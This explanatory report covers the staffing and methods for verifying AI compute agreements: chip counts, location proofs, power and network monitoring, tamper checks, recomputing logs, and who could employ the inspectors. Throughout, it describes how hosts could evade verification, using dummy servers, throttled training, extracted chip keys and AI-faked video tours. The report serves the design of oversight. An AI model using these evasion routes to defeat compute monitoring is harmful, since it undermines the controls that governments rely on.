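If 1% of a site's chips are missing or fake, a sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site holds 30,000 chips or 300,000. If 0.1% are missing or fake, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

Inspectors need to check more than labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends that inspectors confirm that equipment works, look for altered labels and check the identity of the people showing them around.

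Data-centre technicians already know how to open a server and run a diagnostic test, and nuclear inspectors know how to use seals and cameras, so a team with both could start inspections soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could register chips at those factories and follow them to the data centre. Somebody would also have to find the millions of chips that have already left the factories.

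### Confirming where chips are

A chip can help prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a coded message, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns over fibre in five milliseconds must have come from within about 500 kilometres of the server.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit.

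The work needs cryptographers, network engineers, and software engineers who know the chip's internal controls. Chip companies employ many of them. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia is developing its own.

Avellar and Grunewald include this among methods that could be ready in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years. The estimates probably differ because Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart are planning for a government willing to spend billions on cheating. Such a government might extract a chip's secret key and let another device answer in its place. For an agreement between the United States and China, the longer estimate is safer.

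A simpler check is to ask an owner to send in a particular chip at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to get it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Removing a few chips should not be a great burden, since one American computing centre was already replacing about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips each year. But either site would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

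### Watching power and network use

Verifiers need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Sensors can record how much electricity the chips draw, and network taps can copy the data passing between them. Analysts then check whether these records fit the work the operator has declared.

An operator can try to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a finished model uses 20%. Slowing the training to 20% would make it look more like ordinary use, but the training would take twice as long. A determined government might accept that delay.

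One proposal is to let inspectors read the code for an approved task and record its pattern of power use and traffic. After that, they would only need to check whether the chips were still following the pattern. These inspectors would have to understand AI software, and they would see some of the host's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say the inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on contact with their own country. The job would already be hard to fill, and these conditions would make it harder.

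Another method does not require staff to read the code. Network engineers divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the flow of data between groups, so that the groups cannot work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors check the cables and equipment. The restriction might also make some permitted work, such as processing video, impractical.

Staffing depends heavily on the choice of equipment. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If each technician installed 20 devices a day and worked 180 days a year, fitting a device to every chip within a year would take about 5,600 technicians. Fitting one device per rack of 32 chips would take about 175, but the measurements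 would be less precise.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip or server, which requires far fewer monitoring points. This monitoring provides raw evidence of what the chips are doing, but cannot reveal chips that the operator has hidden elsewhere.

Cloud companies, AI developers and makers of networking equipment employ most of the engineers who could do this work. The sensors are fairly simple, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest network taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips.

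### Checking hardware for tampering

Most of these methods fail if someone has secretly altered the equipment. Specialists would look for swapped parts, broken casings and backdoors (hidden functions built in by a supplier or government). They might also scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the design its maker provided. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

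The chip industry has many people with related skills, but it uses "verification" to mean checking that a chip does what its designers intended. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites estimates that this takes 60 to 70% of the cost and time of developing a chip. Most engineers who do this work look for honest mistakes, and fewer specialise in finding something that a capable opponent has tried to hide.

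Each side would need its own specialists, because neither could rely on the other's assurance that a chip was clean. Countries without a chip industry would struggle to find them.

This is among the least ready of the methods. One way to avoid inspecting every AI chip in such detail is to put a simpler, trusted processor beside each one, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one version in one to two years, then produce and install it in another year. Developing equally secure AI chips would take longer.

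### Recomputing declared work

An operator could keep a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors would choose parts of the log at random and rerun the work on computers both sides trust. If the results match, the entry is probably true. If the confirmed entries account for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little time is left for a secret training run.

The sampling formula applies here too. If 1% of equally sized log entries are false, rerunning a random sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rerunning 1% of all the work at a site with 100,000 chips would keep about 1,000 similar chips busy.

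The staff would need to know how to reproduce an AI training run, which is difficult because the same program can give slightly different results each time. They would also need to spot code written to cheat the test. AI developers employ most of the people with this experience, so governments would compete for the same recruits they seek for model testing.

Obtaining trusted computers is another obstacle. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes a jointly verified data centre in one of its main schemes, and Scher and Thiergart warn that creating one could take years of collaboration. Both governments would have to accept the people who build, guard and operate it.

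Small trials have begun. Amodo is building a pilot that recomputes work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. These trials also train people, though the research community is still tiny.

### Export control officers

The existing workforce most like the one compute verification would need is at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Its staff check foreign buyers before some sales and visit them afterwards to see whether the goods, which include advanced AI chips, are where they should be.

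In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, asked Congress for a much larger enforcement unit. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the bureau's whole budget.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

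The unit has already grown. It received $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). In July 2025 it had only 11 export control officers abroad, many of them covering several countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gave the number as 12. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other kinds of officials.

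Congress does not always give the Bureau of Industry and Security what it asks for. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put enforcement spending for that year at about $158 million, $36 million more than the figure Kessler later gave.

Kessler also requested $11.7 million for 38 more engineers and technical experts, about $308,000 per position. They would assess technology and support enforcement cases, so they might not inspect data centres. The bureau does not appear to publish how many of its staff could tell a working AI server from a good fake.

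More staff would not solve all the bureau's problems. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, or OIG (2026), found that the bureau had no detailed procedures for its checks on foreign buyers and that evidence from inspections had not reached supervisors for review. That audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, so practice may have improved. But in June 2026, another audit by OIG (2026) found that the bureau was not effectively monitoring its checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. Managers had not made sure that anyone carried out the unfinished checks OIG examined.

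The bureau's workload is also growing. In November 2026 it issued a rule extending export controls to some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

Its officers know how buyers hide behind front companies and how to compare a shipment with its paperwork, so they would be useful on a team counting chips. They would need engineers to interpret power records or rerun a training task. And 25 people could not be spared from their present work to inspect a rival's data centres.

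### An estimate of inspector numbers

Suppose an agreement covers 40 large sites. A team of six visits each site four times a year and spends ten working days there. That makes

40 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 9,600 person-days a year

If each inspector can spend 180 days a year on visits, the work needs about 53 trained inspectors. The other working days go to travel, training and reports.

Ten days is enough for a fairly thorough count. If the team splits into three pairs and each pair checks six chips an hour for eight hours a day, it can examine 1,440 chips. That gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects about 0.2% of chips.

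Some of the staff will still be in training. About 71% will be fully trained if they serve seven-year terms, and about 61% if they stay two years on average. If trainees do no useful work, the inspectorate needs 75 people with seven-year terms and 88 with two-year average stays. If a trainee does half as much work as a trained colleague, those numbers fall to 62 and 66.

Changing the number of sites or visits matters much more:

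| Assumptions | Trained inspectors needed | Total staff at 71% trained | Total staff at 61% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sites, four visits a year, six people for ten days | 53 | 75 | 88 |
| The same, but one visit a year | 13 | 19 | 22 |
| The same, but monthly visits | 160 | 224 | 264 |
| 40 sites, six people on duty every day of the year | 487 | 681 | 802 |
| 335 sites, four ten-day visits by six people | 447 | 625 | 736 |
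| 1,325 sites, four ten-day visits by six people | 1,767 | 2,473 | 2,913 |
| 10,000 small sites, one two-day visit by two people | 222 | 311 | 366 |

A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number that use more than 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Most data centres do not hold AI chips, so these totals are too high as a count of AI sites, although large data centres have multiplied since 2023.

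An agreement might need to cover small sites because developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. It would also move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. Consolidating chips this way would probably reduce the number of inspectors needed more than any new sensor would, because each site removed from the list means four fewer visits a year.

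As a rough comparison, the IAEA has about one regular inspector for every five facilities and other locations. The first row of the table assumes much closer attention, with nearly two inspectors for every site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculated that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about the same as IAEA verification or less. That conclusion is consistent with an inspectorate of 75 but not with one of 2,500.

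### The people behind the inspectors

The IAEA's safeguards department has about 3.2 employees for every inspector. At the same ratio, an AI inspectorate with 75 inspectors would have about 240 staff in total. It could need a higher ratio, because AI hardware changes much faster than nuclear reactors do.

Analysts would have to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings holding only 15%. Satellite analysts can usually recognise the cooling equipment of a site with 10,000 H100s or more. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

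Finding small sites would depend more on people who know about them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which governments could set up without waiting for new technology. The published list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini had 1,254, so a large secret project could have many potential witnesses. This work needs interviewers and investigators, some of whom could come from the police or financial regulators.

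The inspected country would also need staff. If it provided one escort for each visiting inspector, the basic plan would need another 53 people, each working 180 days a year.

Researchers would probably outnumber inspectors at first. A single method that Scher and Thiergart rate "medium" could take almost 200 experts for a year, nearly four times the work of the 53 trained inspectors. Several such projects could share staff, but the projects would have to begin well before the first inspection.

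Negotiating the inspectors' rights may also take years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that states did not agree on the IAEA's model inspection agreement until thirteen years after the agency was founded. A government that waited for the final text before hiring researchers would lose that time.

### What machines could take over

Cameras, sensors and location checks could reduce travel. If they were reliable enough to replace three of the four yearly visits, the inspectorate in the basic plan would shrink from 75 people to 19. But someone would have to install the equipment, repair it and investigate its alarms.

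Suppose a system checks one million chips every day and gives a false alarm for one in 1,000, or 1,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst can resolve 20 a day, the system needs 50 analysts on duty every day, or about 83 on staff if each works 220 days a year. These analysts would more than cancel the saving. With one false alarm in 10,000, the system would need only about eight analysts on staff.

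AI can generate a convincing view of a server room that does not exist, which is a newer problem for remote inspection by video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unexpected instructions during the call, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. This makes deception harder, but it still requires a trained person. They also suggest using AI to review export documents, which could save a lot of time.

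AI can help engineers check hardware too. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and Alam, 2026) found that it can greatly speed up the work, but calls for engineers to test its conclusions with simulations and formal reasoning. In an inspection, both governments would also have to trust the AI system. A government that built the system alone could design it to miss violations, so specialists would have to examine the system before it could replace any of their colleagues.

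## Where should AI verifiers work, and who should employ them?

AI companies and chipmakers already employ most of the people who could test a frontier model or rerun part of a training log. A government that needs such people can hire them into the civil service at special rates, give the work to a national laboratory, use a private testing firm, borrow company staff as secondees, or set up an international inspectorate with other states. The choices compare roughly as follows:

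| Employer | Pay | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed of hiring | Survival through a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service institute with special pay | Above ordinary government pay, below industry | Free of companies, exposed to ministers | Good after vetting, but companies may withhold models | Months, longer for secret work | Weak unless a law defines its duties |
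| National laboratory | Contractor's scale, below industry | Some distance from politicians, but close to some AI companies | Best for state secrets | Slow where jobs need clearances | Strong |
| Private evaluators | Market rates | Depends on their other customers and owners | Limited by contract and clearance | Fast | The firm survives, but the contract may not |
| Secondees from AI companies | Their employer can keep paying them | Weakest | Deep knowledge of one company, whose rivals may object | Fast | Weak, since either side can end the loan |
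| International inspectorate | Probably the lowest | Strongest against any single government | Whatever the agreement grants | Years | Strong while the agreement lasts |

Most governments would need both permanent staff and outsiders. The safest division is for the permanent staff to decide what to test and what the results mean, while the outsiders build tests, run equipment and explain how a particular model works.

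### Government employees

Special pay narrows the gap with industry but doesn't close it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, without citing a source, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the top salary at UK AISI, about $190,000, is less than half the low end of the engineers' range.

Governments can offer interesting work instead. Under agreements with the American centre, developers provide unreleased models and versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May 2026 the centre had run more than 40 evaluations. Its testers can compare unreleased models from several companies, which they couldn't do while working for a single developer. The centre also draws on the defence, energy, homeland security and health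 agencies through a task force called TRAINS, so it doesn't have to employ every biologist or weapons specialist it needs.

Government employees are independent of companies, but their own agency can have too much control over a result. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard for models' cyber abilities and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch errors. As Budd noted in his letter to the White House, the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

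The agency has cybersecurity expertise that the American centre could not easily match. If the two worked together, the government would also get a second opinion.

### National laboratories

The weapons laboratories are used to secret work and already employ chemists, physicists and computer-security specialists. Livermore and the Energy Department have built a testbed for AI models intended for energy systems, as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reported. Users can attack a model there, measure how easily it fails or leaks information, and compare it with others, according to the Energy Department. The intended users include utilities, AI vendors and research institutions. This work is narrower than testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, but it gives the staff practice in attacking models.

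The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go much further by giving the Energy Department powers that CAISSI lacks. The department would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) on request. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day.

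The bill does much less to help with staffing. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and its testers would need to match the skills of sophisticated attackers, but the bill provides no money, special pay or hiring powers. The missile inspection agency of 1988 needed about five months, even though it could recruit from the armed forces. The Energy Department could probably open an office in 90 days by reassigning laboratory staff, but finding enough people who know how developers train frontier models might take far longer.

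The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so someone who joined in the fifth year could count on only two years' work. Congress could decide the programme's future sooner, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days.

Laboratories tend to outlast administrations. Los Alamos has worked for every president since Franklin Roosevelt, and the weapons budget pays for staff whom an AI programme could borrow. But they are not neutral. They had an interest in continued nuclear testing, and now they have ties to AI companies. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models and gave feedback at an event OpenAI held with them. OpenAI also works with Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia on using its models for research. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that such collaboration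 makes any theft of intellectual property more damaging. Scientists who rely on a company's model for their research also have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The Senate bill's partial remedy is blind evaluations, in which testers presumably would not know whose model they were testing. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the work to other federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But adding an assessor would take time, and the government may have a model for only 30 days.

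### Private evaluators

On 28 October 2026, the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%.

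Scale built the test on a subject the government chose. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale keeps the questions private so developers cannot train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

Private firms can hire quickly, but the partnership still took 20 months to produce its first test. The centre changed its name and director during that time, which may have slowed the work. Fenkell says Scale could now do the same for any subject the government cares about. His claim is plausible, though he is also promoting his company.

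Scale and the centre work under a joint research agreement, which lets the government contribute staff and facilities but not pay the company. Scale therefore has to earn its return elsewhere, and its customers include private companies. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that the stake influenced DualChem, but a government that cited the results against a foreign developer would have to show that none of the developer's competitors had seen the questions.

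### Borrowing staff from AI companies

Secondees from AI companies would arrive with most of the necessary skills. If each stayed exactly two years and needed three months to learn the rules of an agreement, 87.5% of them would be fully trained at any time. This follows from the formula for fixed terms, (T − L) / T, where T is the length of the term and L is the time spent learning. If newcomers needed a year to learn, only 50% would be fully trained. The companies could also keep paying them, which would remove the salary problem.

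Staff seconded from AI companies would be less independent. A Google engineer testing an OpenAI model might learn a competitor's secrets, and one testing a Google model would be judging an employer they expected to return to. Secondees from governments damaged trust in the first UN inspectorate for Iraq, and company secondees could do the same to a body that tests AI.

The United States also has legal and political obstacles. The main scheme for lending outside specialists to federal agencies, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not ordinary companies. The administration reportedly removed Collin Burns as head of the American centre after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, so it seems unlikely to accept someone Anthropic still pays. MeriTalk reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly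 four years at MITRE.

Secondees would be most useful in jobs that give them no say in the verdict. They could get an unfamiliar model running, explain its logs or train government staff.

### An international inspectorate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in stages. National institutes would first test frontier models and build up their existing network. Governments would then agree on safeguards and start monitoring compliance, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. The agency would therefore have experienced staff before it had to inspect anything. But most of the network's members are American allies, so China would have reason to doubt an agency that drew its staff from the network.

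*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council with only the United States and China as its initial members, each with a veto. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, verify how operators used them and test models. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The body's own officials would do the testing, and no government would get access to another country's models without the owner's permission. This would protect commercial secrets better than letting each country's testers examine the other's models.

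The United States and China would still need verifiers of their own. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance written approval from on-site inspectors representing both countries, and the agreement would ban larger runs. The technical body would also depend mainly on national intelligence agencies to find secret projects, as the IAEA does. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the IAEA receives voluntary tips from those agencies and then investigates.

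Scher and colleagues mention a domestic model that could limit the number of inspectors needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Two residents at each of 40 large data centres would total 80, about a sixth of the 487 trained inspectors needed to keep six on duty at each site every day. Cameras would have to cover nights and weekends.

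Such an inspectorate would be hard for one government to weaken, because council decisions require consensus. But either country could withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice, so the staff's job security would depend on relations between Washington and Beijing.

It might make sense to start with a small joint inspection team, which could build the skills and legal precedents for a larger one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had developed from weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

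### Who has inspected past agreements?

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, students and researchers spent two days searching Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements for lessons for AI. In its call for participants, *Research Sprint* (2026), the university's Alva Myrdal Centre asked teams of two to four people for short outputs such as a blog post or data visualisation.

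The database describes 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties behind them, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31. Their percentages imply these numbers:

| Who inspects | Mechanisms in two-party agreements | Mechanisms in wider agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A body the agreement created, or an existing outside body | 3 | 18 |
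| Total | 61 | 38 |

Judging by this record, an agreement between only the United States and China would very probably rely on the two governments' own inspectors. Wider agreements have used international bodies for almost half their mechanisms, partly because hundreds of separate inspections between pairs of states would be hard to coordinate.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the test-ban organisation has a network of 337 facilities. The team therefore proposes an AI monitoring network that would combine data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites to follow up anything unusual. Such an inspectorate would employ more analysts and equipment engineers, and fewer travelling inspectors.

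The finding only weakly supports that design. The team gives the ratio without the counts behind it, and with just 21 mechanisms run by international bodies, a few cases could change it considerably. What is inspected may explain the difference better than who employs the inspectors. Nuclear material can stay in one store under a camera for years, while missiles are moved from place to place.

The United States and the Soviet Union also watched each other by satellite, which the team treated as a separate subject. All ten clauses that protect national technical means, such as satellites, from interference, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from two-party agreements.

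Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. In their data, international bodies run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. However, no state has ever asked the OPCW for a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Both sides would still need specialists to negotiate what level of activity should trigger an inspection.

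In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The top three were START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all two-party agreements in which the parties inspected each other. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 19. The team attributes the high scores to political conditions, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks, and warns against concluding that wider agreements are simply inferior. The team chose the weights behind the scores, though its online tool lets readers change them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which IAEA inspectors verified, came fourth with 49, so international staff can carry out demanding checks if the parties grant them enough access.

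Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI companies while preparing an international inspectorate. This is sensible advice, but it cannot be tested with the database, which covers agreements between states.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments created most nuclear expertise and kept it secret, whereas companies hold most of the expertise in frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list this among the main differences between the two fields. In 1988, the US government staffed an inspection agency with people it already employed, but this is a weaker precedent for AI because no army unit is full of engineers who have trained a frontier model. However, a researcher can learn most of an evaluator's skills without a security clearance, so governments can recruit much more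 widely than the weapons laboratories could.

The difference strengthens the case for independent critics. Few people outside the laboratories could dispute a claim about a warhead's reliability, and AI companies now have a similar advantage over governments. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Evaluators recruited from industry would therefore often have worked for a company they had to examine.

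Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Inspectors could tell an SS-25 missile from a banned SS-20 by measuring the neutrons it emitted, but no instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Two honest evaluators may disagree about that, so who employs them matters more than it did for missile inspectors.

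AI skills also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. A seven-year term would cover between 3.5 and 14 such cycles. A limit on service would therefore harm an AI inspectorate less than it harms the OPCW, if new staff came straight from current technical work. But regular practice matters even more for AI evaluators than it did for nuclear specialists. Warhead designers could rely on their test experience for years, while an evaluator who lost access to new models might fall behind within a year.

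Other skills stay useful much longer, such as noticing what a declaration leaves out or dealing with a nervous host. An AI inspectorate would still need some long-serving staff for these.

Private employers will probably keep technical experts in practice between agreements, as oil and mining companies did with seismologists. A government therefore has less reason to worry about losing its AI engineers than about losing its negotiators and inspection planners, whom few companies need. The State Department's record is still relevant to those two groups.

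A strict agreement could remove this private market. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit large training runs, research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and the teaching of such research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Many of them would lose their work just when governments needed verifiers, so the first months of an agreement would be a good time to recruit. Scher and colleagues cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for paying researchers to work in a state's interest.

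Several years later, hardly anyone would have recent experience training a large model. Inspectors could forget what a secret training run looks like, just as weapons designers lost practice after nuclear testing stopped. The inspectorate would then need its own supervised test bed to keep inspectors in practice.

### How much of the work could AI systems do?

AI systems could take over much of the routine testing work. If 30 models answer DualChem's 600 questions, somebody has to mark 18,000 answers. At five minutes each, that takes 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one person. An AI system could do it far faster. A chemist could estimate the system's error rate to within about five percentage points by re-marking 400 answers chosen at random, which would take about 33 hours.

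Such a sample would probably miss rare mistakes. If the AI system wrongly passed ten dangerous answers, the sample would have only about a 20% chance of including any of them. Chemists would need to look separately at the answers most likely to be dangerous.

But AI systems might not choose those answers reliably. Scale found that models' assessments of how serious a dual-use question was differed significantly from experts'. Models also answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale expected models to refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering a flagged question may reflect how a developer trained the model to behave. The disagreement over seriousness is more worrying for an evaluator, who must decide which results to warn ministers about.

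Verifiers need similar judgement to decide whether a failed attack on a model was thorough, and whether a set of questions measures the danger that an agreement is meant to limit. The DualChem results cover only chemistry, and models may do better in other fields. For now, the results support using AI to run and mark tests under the supervision of people who can overrule it.

Independence is also a problem when evaluators use AI assistants, because some of the best assistants come from the companies whose models governments want to test. An evaluator could have several developers' models grade the same answers and examine the disagreements, or run an open-weight model on government computers. Models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

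Automation could also make it harder to train new evaluators. A new evaluator probably learns to recognise a suspicious answer by reading many answers, much as IAEA inspectors learn to spot tampered seals. If AI systems do all the marking, beginners will lose that practice. An institute could have beginners re-mark the random samples beside an experienced chemist, which would both train them and check the AI system.
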